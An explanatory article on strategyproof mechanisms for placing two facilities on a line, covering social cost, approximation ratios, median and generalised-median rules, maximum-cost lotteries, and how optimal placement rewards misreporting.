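# Strategyproof location of two facilities on a line

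## The setting: private positions, reports and a planner who cannot charge

Strategyproof facility location is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual interests into collective decisions. A planner wants to place public facilities conveniently for a group of people, but has to ask them where they are because only they know. Anyone who expects a false answer to bring a facility closer has a reason to give one. A placement rule is strategyproof if no one can ever benefit from a false answer. With two facilities on a line, the question is how much convenience the planner must give up to get such a rule.

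Suppose a town wants to build two libraries on one long street. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games*, start from much the same case: a government asks residents for their home addresses before it decides where several libraries should go. Every resident wants one of the libraries as near as possible. The government wants the distances between residents and their nearest libraries to add up to as little as possible, a total known as the social cost. It cannot simply trust the answers. (A real town hall could look up most home addresses, so it helps to think of the answer as the spot where a resident would most like a library to be. That may be her workplace or her daughter's school, and no register contains it.)

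To turn this into mathematics, number the residents from 1 to n and call them agents. Agent i has a true position xᵢ, a point on the line, which she knows and the planner does not. Each agent reports a position, true or false, and the list of all n reports is the location profile, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A mechanism is a rule f that turns every location profile into two facility positions, y₁ and y₂, or into a lottery over such pairs. The planner fixes the rule before anyone reports, and it has to cover every list of reports that could conceivably come in. An agent's individual cost is the distance from her true position to the nearer facility:

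cost(y, xᵢ) = min( |y₁ − xᵢ| , |y₂ − xᵢ| )

If the libraries are at 2 and 11, an agent at 4 has an individual cost of 2, her distance to the nearer library. Under a lottery, her cost is the expected value of that distance.

The formula assumes that the two libraries are interchangeable, that they never fill up, and that the farther one is worth nothing to an agent. Ehlers (2001), in *Multiple Public Goods and Lexicographic Preferences*, pointed out that a reader whose preferred library lacks the book she wants will go to the other one. In his model, agents compare their preferred libraries first and use the second ones to break ties. Other models change which information is private. In *Discrete Truthful Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location* (2026), the planner knows where everyone is, the agents report which of two different facilities they want, and each agent bears the total distance to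 all the facilities she approves. Results for one of these problems do not automatically carry over to another.

### What strategyproofness demands

Suppose four residents live at 0, 4, 10 and 12, and the planner splits their reported positions into a lower half and an upper half and builds a library at the average of each. If everyone is honest, the libraries go to 2 and 11, and the resident at 4 travels a distance of 2. If she reports 8 instead, the lower half becomes 0 and 8, and its library moves to 4, where she lives. The resident at 0, who told the truth, then has to travel 4 instead of 2. The planner cannot detect the lie from the reports alone.

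A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can ever lower her individual cost by a false report, whatever the others report. Write x₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except agent i, and xᵢ′ for some false position that she might report. Then the condition is

cost( f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ ) ≤ cost( f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ )

for every agent i, every location profile x and every xᵢ′. On the left is her cost when she tells the truth, on the right her cost when she lies. Both sides measure the distance from xᵢ, her true position, since a lie moves the library and not the resident. In the example the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so the averaging rule fails.

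Strategyproofness requires truth-telling to be optimal for every profile of reports because an agent does not know what the others will report, and they may be lying too. If truth-telling were optimal only for some combinations of the other reports, her best report would depend on which combination she expected. Under a strategyproof mechanism, she can report her true position without knowing anything about the other agents, and the planner needs no theory of what agents believe about one another.

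A planner who had a probability distribution over where people live might settle for a weaker requirement, that honesty be best on average under that distribution. Economists often take this approach, which they call Bayesian. Nisan, in an introduction to mechanism design written for computer scientists, describes the worst-case, non-Bayesian view as the common one in computer science, and the literature on facility location mostly takes that view. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, call strategyproofness "a rather stringent and fragile property", because a rule has to withstand manipulation in every possible instance. For example, when the residents live at 0, 0, 10 and 10, the averaging rule puts a library at each resident's home, but a single profile in which one resident can gain by lying is enough to disqualify it.

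The condition also links a mechanism's outcomes at different profiles, and most of the theory depends on this link. Suppose that, given honest reports, a strategyproof mechanism places a library at 2 and none nearer to the agent at 4. Then, as long as the other reports stay the same, no report of hers can bring a library strictly between 2 and 6, since she would gain by misreporting. The outcome at one profile therefore restricts the outcomes at infinitely many others. The restriction applies in both directions: if two profiles differ only in agent i's report, she must not prefer the second outcome when her true position is the one reported in the first profile, or the first outcome when her true position is the one reported in the second.

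The inequality is weak, so a strategyproof mechanism may leave an agent indifferent between the truth and some lie. The usual assumption is that an agent with nothing to gain from lying will be honest. Strategyproofness rules out profitable lies by a single agent. Group strategyproofness, a stronger property, also rules out joint lies from which every member of a coalition gains.

### Rules that nobody would want to manipulate

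Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A planner who ignores the reports and always builds at 0 and 100 has a strategyproof mechanism, because no report changes the outcome. But if all the agents live near 5,000, both facilities will be far from them.

The planner could do slightly better by building one library wherever resident 1 says she is and the other on the town square. Resident 1 always has a library at her door if she tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie, and the other residents' reports have no effect. She is a dictator, meaning an agent whose reported position always receives a facility. A dictator here has less power than one in voting theory, who settles the whole outcome, because she fixes the position of only one library and the other is placed in some different way.

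Most people would consider resident 1's privilege unfair. A mechanism is anonymous if the outcome depends on the reported positions and not on who reported them, so the libraries would stay where they were if two residents swapped reports. An anonymous mechanism cannot have a dictator when three agents report different positions. Suppose agent 1 always received a facility at her report. If she swapped reports with agent 2, she would receive a facility at agent 2's original report. By anonymity the swap does not change the outcome, so there must already have been a facility there. The same argument applies to agent 3, so the mechanism would need three facilities. Anonymity also simplifies the notation. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) considers only anonymous mechanisms and therefore writes every profile as a list in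 nondecreasing order, without recording which agent reported which position.

### Why the planner cannot charge

With money the difficulty would disappear. The standard device is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each agent for the harm that her presence does to everyone else. Applied to the libraries, it works as follows. The planner chooses the two positions that minimise the sum of all reported distances. Agent i then pays the total distance that the others have to cover, minus the total they would have had to cover if the planner had left her out of the calculation. Her full burden is her own distance plus this payment:

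own distance + (others' distances) − (others' distances without her) = social cost − a constant

The last term does not depend on her report, so she wants the social cost, with her own distance measured truthfully, to be as small as possible. The planner minimises exactly this if she reports her true position, so she cannot gain by lying. Lu and colleagues note that this mechanism would solve the facility problem optimally if payment were allowed. The argument assumes that a metre of walking has the same monetary price for every resident.

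Often, however, the planner can't charge. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, give ethical and institutional reasons. Many political decisions have to be made without money changing hands, and although patients and their relatives can arrange a trade of organ donors, the law forbids paying for an organ. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, add a practical reason from their own field, that security and banking problems make payments on the internet hard to implement. Libraries are a much less convincing example than elections, since towns often charge fees, but few people would accept billing a citizen because her ballot had changed the result.

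Without payments, a planner generally has few strategyproof rules to choose from. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting, if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorial. Schummer and Vohra avoid this result by restricting the preferences that people can have, as does the literature on facility location. A resident of a street likes a library site better the nearer it is to her, so her whole ranking of sites follows from one number, her position. This strong restriction makes room for strategyproof rules that are not dictatorial.

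### What a position can stand for

The line can represent things other than a street. Procaccia and Tennenholtz say the facility can stand for any public good, and in one of their examples an agent's position is the national income tax rate she prefers, on a scale from 50 per cent at the far left to 0 per cent at the far right. Chan and colleagues mention setting a classroom's temperature and choosing a committee to represent people with different political views.

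Not all of these examples extend to two facilities. Procaccia and Tennenholtz introduce the tax example for a single facility, and a country normally has one tax schedule, so a citizen cannot choose between two rates. The classroom example needs a second room at a different temperature and free choice between the rooms. A committee of two fits more easily, provided that each voter cares only about the member closer to her own views. In general, the model applies where everyone can choose freely between two versions of the same thing.

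Tax rates also lie between fixed limits, as do addresses on a real street, so some papers restrict positions to an interval. Ehlers uses the interval from 0 to 1. Other papers use the whole line, where an agent may report a point as far out as she likes. Procaccia and Tennenholtz work on the whole line and state that their results also hold on an interval.

### Where the problem came from

The street model comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 studied two competing firms choosing where to set up shop when every customer goes to the closer one. Miyagawa (2001), in *Locating libraries on a street*, replaced the firms with a planner who builds two identical public facilities, such as libraries, parks or bridges, and asked where they should go. Ehlers credits him, for work dating from 1998, with the first normative study of Hotelling's model. Miyagawa's theorem is about solidarity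 among the residents. Lying became a central concern in later work in the same tradition, such as Heo's *Strategy-proof rules for two public goods* (2013), which finds the rules that satisfy a set of axioms including strategyproofness and anonymity.

Economists in this line of work start from agents' rankings of pairs of sites. Each agent compares two pairs by the better site in each, as in the library model, but the strength of preferences is not assumed to be something that can be added up across agents. Outcomes are therefore judged by pass-or-fail tests such as Pareto efficiency, which an outcome passes if no alternative is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. When two rules both pass or both fail, the test does not show how much they differ in quality.

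Procaccia and Tennenholtz, who first presented their paper at a conference in 2009, replaced rankings with distances, which can be added to give the planner a number to minimise. They proposed accepting a placement worse than the best one if strategyproofness requires it, and measuring how much worse by comparing its social cost with the smallest achievable, which the literature writes as OPT. Computer scientists already made comparisons of this kind, which they call approximation, mainly for problems where the best solution takes too long to compute. The best placement of two facilities on a line can be computed quickly, so any shortfall comes from the requirement that nobody gain by misreporting their position.

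Procaccia and Tennenholtz expected computer scientists to find "without money" the new part of their title, because approximate mechanisms in that field almost always used payments. They expected "approximate" to be new to economists, who had studied rules without money for decades in matching and voting. The paper traces its approach to earlier work by Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia on learning from data supplied by people with a stake in the result.

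The approach spread quickly to other problems, such as dividing items between people and selecting winners from a group whose members vote for one another. Research on the original model also continues. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2026) still places the agents on a line, and one of its proofs uses only two location profiles, which differ by a single misreport.

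## Social cost and how far a mechanism falls short of the best placement

For a pair of facility positions y and a location profile x, the social cost is the sum of all the individual costs:

SC(y, x) = cost(y, x₁) + cost(y, x₂) + … + cost(y, xₙ)

Under a lottery over pairs of positions, the social cost is the expected value of the sum. The benchmark is the smallest social cost that any two positions achieve for the profile:

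OPT(x) = the minimum of SC(y, x) over all pairs y = (y₁, y₂)

OPT depends only on the agents' true positions. A planner who knew them could achieve it, so it is a natural standard for a planner who has to ask the agents where they are.

### Finding the best placement

Finding the best placement of two facilities for n agents requires checking only n − 1 pairs of positions. Agents to the left of the midpoint between the facilities are nearer to the left facility, and agents to the right of it are nearer to the right one, so a single cut divides the ordered agents into two groups. Within each group, the total distance is smallest when the facility is at the median, the position of the middle agent. Procaccia and Tennenholtz therefore try each cut, put a facility at the median of each group, and keep the placement with the smallest total distance.

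The example has five agents, at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. When a group has an even number of members, any point between the middle two is equally good, and the table uses the left member's position, as Fullerton and colleagues do.

| Left group | Right group | Facilities | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0 and 2 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 9, 10 | 0 and 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 1 and 9 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
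| 0, 1, 2, 9 | 10 | 1 and 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

OPT is 3. Some of the other totals are too high because they assign each agent to her own group's facility. In the second row, the total for the agent at 2 uses her distance of 7 to the facility at 9, although the facility at 0 is only 2 away. The true social cost of that placement is 4. The smallest total is still OPT, because a cut's total is never lower than the true social cost of its placement, and the two are equal at the best cut.

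In data analysis, this task is called one-dimensional k-medians clustering. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an exact method whose running time, once the points are sorted, grows in proportion to the number of points times the number of groups. With two facilities on a line, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. In the plane the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method that works for any number of groups.

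That ease is unusual in research on truthful mechanisms. According to Procaccia and Tennenholtz, earlier work dealt mostly with problems whose optimum nobody can compute in reasonable time, or whose optimum no truthful mechanism can reach even with payments, such as assigning tasks to machines that each report how long every task would take them. Neither obstacle applies to the two libraries, so any gap between a strategyproof mechanism and OPT comes from the need to get honest reports without money.

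### The approximation ratio

The approximation ratio of a mechanism f is the smallest number ρ for which

SC(f(x), x) ≤ ρ · OPT(x) for every location profile x.

A mechanism's approximation ratio is the largest value of its social cost divided by OPT over all profiles. (Strictly, it is a supremum, because the quotient may approach a value that no profile reaches.) A mechanism with ratio 1 always finds a best placement. The Two-Extremes mechanism, which builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports, puts the facilities of the example at 0 and 10, for a social cost of 4 against an OPT of 3. Its approximation ratio is therefore at least 4/3, and other profiles may give a larger quotient. The ratio may grow with the number of agents, n, and it counts as bounded if it never exceeds some function of n.

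A mechanism chooses locations using reported positions, but social cost depends on true positions. The two sets of positions are the same only if people report honestly, so the literature computes the approximation ratio for strategyproof mechanisms, which give no one a reason to lie. A rule that picks the best placement for the reported positions has a ratio of 1 if everyone is honest. If people misreport, its placement may not be the best for their true positions.

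The ratio of social cost to OPT does not depend on the unit of length, because changing from kilometres to metres multiplies both by 1,000. A proof can therefore set a convenient distance to 1 without loss of generality. A mechanism may work differently on short and long streets, but the same standard applies to both.

The other consequence concerns profiles in which all agents stand at only two points. OPT is then zero, and a mechanism with a bounded ratio must have a social cost of zero as well:

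When four agents are at 0, 0, 0 and 7, placing the facilities at 0 and 7 gives a social cost of 0, so OPT = 0. Placing them at 0 and 6.99 gives a social cost of 0.01, which exceeds every multiple of OPT.

A mechanism with a bounded ratio must therefore put a facility exactly on each of the two points, and a lottery must do so with probability 1. This holds however large the bound is, and even when 999 residents live at one end of the street and one lives at the other.

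The mechanism is almost as constrained near such profiles. Fullerton and colleagues prove that OPT never changes by more than the total distance the agents move, because the planner can leave the facilities where they were, and then each agent's cost rises by at most the distance she moved. So if one of the three agents at 0 moves to 0.01, OPT is at most 0.01, and the social cost of a mechanism with ratio 4 can be at most 0.04.

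### What the measure takes for granted

Adding distances assumes that a metre is the same burden for everyone. A 500-metre walk may be easy for one resident and stop her neighbour from visiting the library, but both walks add the same amount to the sum. The economists who first studied the problem avoided comparing people's burdens by working with rankings. But rankings alone don't rule out some very poor placements. In the example above, placing the facilities at 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient, because the agents there walk no distance and any other placement would make at least one of them worse off. The agents at 9 and 10, however, walk 8 and 9, and the social cost is 18, six times OPT. Without some way of weighing one person's walk against another's, the planner can't call this worse than facilities at 1 and 9. Adding distances is a crude way of doing that, but it needs no information beyond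 the positions.

Judging a mechanism by its worst profile gives the planner a guarantee that doesn't depend on a forecast of where people live. But the worst profile may not resemble any actual town, and mechanisms with the same worst-case ratio can perform very differently on other profiles. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier* compares two lotteries, the Proportional mechanism and the Global Pair mechanism, which both draw two agents at random and build at their reports, but with different odds. Each has an approximation ratio of exactly 4. The paper assigns each profile a number h between 0 and 1, which is low when the agents live close to the two best sites relative to the distance between those sites, and high when they are scattered. The expected social cost is at most (4 − h/2) · OPT for the Proportional mechanism and at most (3 + h) · OPT for the Global Pair mechanism.

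For two compact villages far apart, h is close to 0. The guarantees are then about 4 and about 3, and on some profiles of this kind the two lotteries come close to those values. A planner who knew she was dealing with two villages would have a reason to choose Global Pair that the approximation ratios alone would not give her. The worst case is still the right measure for a planner who knows nothing, but most planners know something.

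### Counting the difference instead of the ratio

The ratio is 2 whether someone walks 20 metres where 10 were possible or 4 kilometres where 2 were possible. In *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, Golomb and Tzamos (2017) argue that people often care about the difference, and that a promise in kilometres is easier to understand than one in multiples. Their additive error is the largest amount, over all profiles, by which the mechanism's average cost exceeds the smallest possible average cost. They use the average because the error in the sum would grow with the number of agents. The error also doubles when all distances double, so they confine the agents to the interval from 0 to 1, where an error of 1/4 is a quarter of the street's length.

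Measuring mechanisms by additive error instead of approximation ratio can reverse their ranking. Suppose the planner ignores all reports and always builds at 1/4 and 3/4. The approximation ratio is unbounded, because OPT is zero when everyone lives at 0, but the additive error is at most 1/4, because nobody is ever more than 1/4 away from a facility. Two-Extremes can have a larger additive error. With 100 residents, one at each end of the street and 98 in the middle, its average walk is 0.49, while the best placement gives 0.005, so its additive error is 0.485.

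Golomb and Tzamos improve on 1/4 with the fifths mechanism, a strategyproof rule that sorts the reported locations and places facilities at the reports one fifth and four fifths of the way along the list. Its additive error is 1/5. With nine residents at 0 and one at 1, however, it places both facilities at 0, so the resident at 1 has to travel the whole street. The average cost is 0.1, while a facility at each location would reduce it to zero. The additive error on this profile is therefore only 0.1, but the approximation ratio is unbounded.

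Which answer is better depends on the application. On a 5-kilometre street, an additive error of 1/5 allows an average walk one kilometre longer than the best, even where the best is a few metres. The guarantee also depends on where the planner says the street ends. In favour of the additive measure, real streets have finite length, and with ten residents, a lone resident at the far end counts for only a tenth of the average.

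*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (Qin, Fang and Liu, 2026) uses another benchmark, for a setting where one facility already exists and the planner adds a second. It compares a mechanism's improvement over the existing situation with the largest improvement a new facility could bring. This benchmark doesn't carry over to the original problem, which starts with no facility and so has no status quo to improve on.

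### The maximum cost

Social cost also takes no account of how the burden is spread. Put 50 agents at 0, 50 at 1 and one at 20. The best placement by social cost is 0 and 1, and the whole total of 19 falls on the agent at 20. With facilities at 0.5 and 20 nobody walks more than 0.5, but the total rises to 50. Someone who cares most about the worst-off resident would choose the second placement, and the usual measure for that is the maximum cost:

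MC(y, x) = the largest of cost(y, x₁), …, cost(y, xₙ)

Chan and colleagues call social cost the utilitarian objective and maximum cost the egalitarian one. The approximation ratio is defined as before, with the smallest achievable maximum cost in place of OPT. Minimizing the maximum cost has the opposite weakness. In this example, it adds 31 units of walking in total to spare one person a longer walk, and it would add far more if the two groups were larger.

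The midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost agents divides the agents into two groups. If d is the length of the longer group, measured from its first agent to its last, Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that the smallest possible maximum cost is d/2. A facility in the middle of the longer group is d/2 from its outermost agents, and no placement does better. For agents at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, the groups have lengths 2 and 1, so d is 2 and the optimum is 1. Two-Extremes puts its facilities at the leftmost and rightmost agents, so its maximum cost is d and its ratio is 2, however many agents there are. Under social cost, its ratio grows with the number of agents.

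No deterministic strategyproof mechanism has an approximation ratio below 2 for the maximum cost when there are at least three agents. The following proof is a version of Procaccia and Tennenholtz's argument. Suppose some mechanism had a ratio below 2, and put agents at 0, 1 and 10. The optimum is 1/2, so the mechanism must keep everyone's cost below 1. One facility must therefore be near 10, and the other at some point z strictly between 0 and 1. Now suppose the agent at 1 is at z instead. The optimum for agents at 0, z and 10 is z/2, so by the same reasoning the left facility must lie strictly between 0 and z, which gives the agent at z a positive cost. If she reports 1, the facility moves to z and her cost falls to 0, so the mechanism is not strategyproof. Any further agents can be placed at 10 without affecting the argument.

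A lottery can do better. The one that Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose chooses among three symmetrical placements:

- with probability 1/2, it builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports
- with probability 1/6, it builds at a distance d inward from each of them
- with probability 1/3, it builds at a distance d/2 inward from each of them

The maximum cost is d in the first two cases and d/2 in the third, which averages to 5d/6, or 5/3 of the optimum. With these probabilities, agents cannot gain by lying. Suppose an agent in the left half tells a lie that increases d by Δ. At best, the site at d/2, which has probability 1/3, moves Δ/2 closer to her, while the site at d, which has probability 1/6, moves Δ farther away. The expected gain and loss are both Δ/6, so she gains nothing. Most of the proof consists of checking the other possible lies.

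The same paper proves that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3/2. The idea is clearest with one facility and agents at 0 and 1. Wherever the facility goes, its distances to the two agents add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the agent at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If she reports 2 instead, the facility's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, or she would gain by lying. But when the agents really are at 0 and 2, the maximum cost is 1 plus the facility's distance from 1, so its expected value is at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1. With two facilities, a third agent very far away needs the second facility near her, and the same bound holds up to an arbitrarily small amount.

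Nobody seems to have closed the gap between 3/2 and 5/3. *Facility Location Games Beyond Single-Peakedness* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists both as the best known bounds, and Qin and colleagues still gave the same two in August 2026. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also left open whether their lottery is group strategyproof.

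## One facility: why the median needs no sacrifice

With a single facility, the planner can build at the median, the position of the middle agent. This minimizes the social cost, and nobody can gain by lying.

### The median minimises the total distance

Suppose the agents are again at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, but the planner builds only one library. The median is 2, and the distances to it add up to 2 + 1 + 0 + 7 + 8 = 18. If the planner moves the library to 3, the three agents at 0, 1 and 2 each walk 1 farther and the two at 9 and 10 each walk 1 less, so the total rises to 19.

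The same count works for any odd number of agents, n = 2k + 1. At least k + 1 agents stand at the median or to its left. If the planner moves the facility a distance t to the right of the median, each of them walks exactly t farther, while each of the remaining agents, at most k of them, walks at most t less. The total distance rises by at least (k + 1)t − kt = t. The same holds for a move to the left, so every other position gives a larger total.

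With an even number of agents, moving the facility from one of the two middle positions towards the other lengthens as many trips as it shortens, so every point between them is equally good.

### An agent can only push the median away

Now suppose the agent at 1 wants the library closer than 2. If she reports any position up to 2, the middle report is still 2. If she reports 5, the reports become 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, the library moves to 5, and she has to walk 4 instead of 1.

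If an agent stands to the left of m, at least k + 1 of the other agents report m or something larger. They are a majority of the 2k + 1 reports, so the median cannot fall below m whatever she reports. She can only leave it where it is or push it to the right, away from her. The mirror image of this argument applies to an agent to the right of m, and an agent at m already has a cost of zero. The argument holds whatever the other agents report.

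Under the median rule, if four of five agents report 0, 2, 9 and 10, the fifth can put the library anywhere from 2 to 9, but not outside that range. Economists call this range her option set. The rule builds the library at the point in the set nearest her report. She cannot change the set, so she does best by reporting her true location.

Unlike the median, the mean lets an agent gain by misreporting. With reports 0, 0 and 9, the mean is 3, and the agent at 9 has to travel 6. If she reports 27, the mean moves to 9, where she lives. Misreporting can still work when all reports must lie on a street with fixed ends. On a street from 0 to 9 with agents at 0, 6 and 9, the mean is 5, and the agent at 6 can move it to her location by reporting 9. The mean also does worse on the planner's measure, total distance. For agents at 0, 0 and 9, the total is 12 with the mean and 9 with the median.

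Even with one facility, no strategyproof rule always minimizes the maximum cost. The optimal site is the midpoint between the outermost agents, so with agents at 0 and 1, the agent at 1 can move the facility from 1/2 to 1 by reporting 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the optimal maximum cost, the same limit as with two facilities.

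### Lies told together

Group strategyproofness, the protection against joint lies, comes in two versions:

- The weak version, the one already mentioned, rules out only joint lies from which every member of the coalition strictly gains.
- The strong version also rules out joint lies from which at least one member gains and no member loses.

The median satisfies the strong version. Suppose a joint lie moves the median to the right of m. Then at least one agent located at m or to its left must have reported a position to the right of m, since otherwise a majority of reports would still be at or to the left of m. This agent is in the coalition and is worse off, because the facility has moved away from her. The same argument applies to a move to the left.

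Procaccia and Tennenholtz designed a lottery for the maximum cost that is group strategyproof in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. It builds at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. Its ratio of 3/2 is the best a strategyproof lottery can achieve. If the agents are at 0, 5 and 10 and the outer two report 2 and 8, each of those two still has an expected distance of 5, but the middle agent's falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

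Procaccia and Tennenholtz prefer the weak definition because, without payments, an agent who gains nothing has no incentive to join a coalition. This assumption is more reasonable for strangers than for friends. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, observes that group strategyproofness is in general considerably stronger than individual strategyproofness, but that voting on a line is an exception.

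### Preferences with a single peak

The only fact about distance that the proof of the median's strategyproofness needs is that an agent likes the facility less as it moves farther from her in one direction. Duncan Black introduced preferences of this kind in 1948, and economists call them single-peaked. Each agent has a favourite position p, her peak, and of two positions on the same side of p she prefers the nearer one. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent. It would be surprising if he preferred 70 per cent to 40 per cent.

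The definition does not compare positions on opposite sides of the peak. A resident at 4 may prefer a library at 7 to one at 3 because the way to 3 is uphill, and the median is still strategyproof for her. Distance costs are the symmetric special case, in which two sites equally far from an agent are equally good. (The proof that the median minimises the total does need distances.)

Black studied majority votes. The median beats every other site in a head-to-head vote. If the other site is to the left of the median, for example, the middle agent and everyone to her right prefer the median, and they are a majority.

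Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof when three or more options can win and voters may rank them in any order. The theorem does not apply to single-peaked preferences because they exclude most rankings. Of the 120 ways to rank five options along a line, only 16 are single-peaked.

### Moulin's phantoms

The median is not the only strategyproof rule for one facility. Building at the leftmost report also works, as does building at the second report from the left, or the third, by the same kind of counting. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found every rule that is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient. Each of them adds n − 1 fixed points to the n reports and builds at the median of the whole list:

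f(x) = median( x₁, …, xₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ )

The planner chooses the fixed points α before anyone reports, and may place some at −∞ or +∞. The resulting rules are the generalised medians. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Border and Jordan with the idea of treating the fixed points as "phantom" voters, whose votes never change.

These rules qualify because the proof for the ordinary median, which counts reports on either side, still works when some of the other reports come from phantoms. The rules are also efficient. Because there are only n − 1 phantoms and n agents, the facility always lands between the leftmost and rightmost agents, and any move from there takes it farther from one of them.

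Showing that no other rule qualifies is harder, but the argument is short for two agents on a street from 0 to 10. Let b be the position the rule picks when the reports are 0 and 10. If one report stays at 10, the leftmost point of the other agent's option set is b, because a strategyproof rule must give an agent at 0 the point in her option set nearest to her. The set contains 10, because efficiency requires building at 10 when both agents are there. It has no gaps, because an agent just inside a gap's left edge would get that edge, which lies to the left of both agents, and efficiency forbids this. So the option set is the whole stretch from b to 10, and the facility goes to the median of 10, b and the agent's report. The same reasoning, with that agent's report fixed and the other one varying, gives the median of b and the two reports for every profile.

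If b is 4, reports of 1 and 9 put the facility at 4, reports of 6 and 9 put it at 6, and reports of 1 and 3 put it at 3. The facility stays at 4 unless both agents want it moved in the same direction, and then it moves only to the nearer agent's report. Moulin's later paper describes the version for n agents, with all n − 1 phantoms at one point, as the rule most strongly biased towards the status quo.

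Other choices of phantoms give different rules. If all of them are at the far left, the facility goes to the leftmost agent. If half are at each end, the result is the ordinary median. Spacing them evenly along the street gives a rule that approximates the mean. For three agents on a street from 0 to 9, that means phantoms at 3 and 6. If the agents report 0, 0 and 9, the median of 0, 0, 3, 6 and 9 is 3, which is also the mean of the reports. The agent at 9 cannot pull the facility towards her by lying, because any report above 3 leaves it at 3 and any report below 3 moves it further away. The total distance is 12, compared with 9 under the ordinary median, so a planner who wants the smallest social cost should still use the ordinary median. A planner who thinks the lone resident deserves a shorter trip can use the evenly spaced phantoms, which also give no one a reason to lie.

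The family becomes even larger if the planner drops either efficiency or anonymity. If she drops efficiency, there are n + 1 phantoms, as Weymark explains, and she can use them to keep the facility within part of the street. If she drops anonymity, she can give some groups of agents more influence than others, and a rule then has one parameter for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups.

Moulin allowed all single-peaked preferences, while the library model allows only distance costs. A rule then has to deter lying under fewer preferences, so additional rules might be strategyproof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, show that some are, but that none of these is efficient. For example, suppose the only vacant plots are at 2 and 8, and the planner builds on the plot nearer the median report, choosing 2 in a tie. With distance costs, nobody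 can gain by lying. But if the middle agent stands at 4 and prefers 8 because the way to 2 is uphill, she may gain by reporting 9. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, equate the strategyproof rules for one facility with the generalised medians, which is correct for distance costs as long as the rule can put the facility anywhere on the line. The anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules are still exactly the medians with n − 1 phantoms.

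The two proofs about the median rely on two properties of the problem. First, all the agents share one facility, so an agent has no other to go to when it moves away from her. Second, that facility serves a fixed set of agents, so a lie changes one report but not the set of agents whose reports determine the median. With two facilities, a lie can also change which agents each facility serves.

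## Why the best placement of two facilities rewards lying

Suppose the planner always places the two facilities to minimize the agents' total distance to their nearest facility, based on the positions they report, and four agents live at -10, 0, 0 and 11. The planner builds at 0 and 11, because two agents live at 0 and the agent at 11 is farther from 0 than the agent at -10 is. The agent at -10 walks 10, and the others don't have to walk.

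Now suppose she reports -12, which makes her look like the more remote of the two.

| Placement | Total distance if she reports -10 | Total distance if she reports -12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Her reported position and 0 | 11 | 11 |

The planner builds at -12 and 0. Since she really lives at -10, she walks 2 instead of 10. The agent at 11, who told the truth, walks 11 instead of 0, and the true social cost rises from 10 to 13.

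Any report between -11 and -20 makes her better off, and the best are those just beyond -11. If she reports a point past -20, the new facility is no closer to her than the one at 0, so she walks 10, the same as if she had been honest. Exaggerating never hurts her with these neighbours, but it can with others. If the agent on the right lived at 9 instead of 11, an honest report would put a facility where she lives, and a report of -12 would put it 2 away. To lie safely, she needs a fairly good idea of where the others live.

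The agent at 11 can also gain by lying. If she expects a report of -12, she can report 13. The facilities then go to 0 and 13, and she walks 2 instead of 11. The second facility goes to whoever claims to live farther out, and there is no penalty for lying.

### How much a liar can gain

The lie cut the agent's walk to a fifth of its length. Fullerton and colleagues show that a lie can shorten the walk by an arbitrarily large factor. They put four agents at -z, 0, 0 and z + ε, where ε is a small positive distance. If everyone reports honestly, the planner builds at 0 and z + ε, and the agent at -z walks z. If she reports -z - 2ε instead, she appears to be ε farther from 0 than the agent on the right. The planner then builds at -z - 2ε and 0, and she walks only 2ε.

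Lying shortens her walk by a factor of z/(2ε), which has no upper limit. In the example above, z = 10 and ε = 1, so the factor is 5. If z is 10 kilometres and ε is 5 metres, a lie of 10 metres shortens her walk from 10 kilometres to 10 metres. The best placement therefore fails even the weaker requirement that a rule limit the gain from lying to some constant factor.

The gain can be so large because a small change in one report can move the best placement a long way. When the agent moves her report by 10 metres, one facility moves from 0 to her end of the street, and the other moves from the far end to 0. A single facility placed at the median never moves farther than the report that changed.

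### What a report decides

With two facilities, an agent's report can affect both where the planner cuts the line into groups and the median of the agent's own group. The argument that the median is strategyproof assumes that the groups stay the same.

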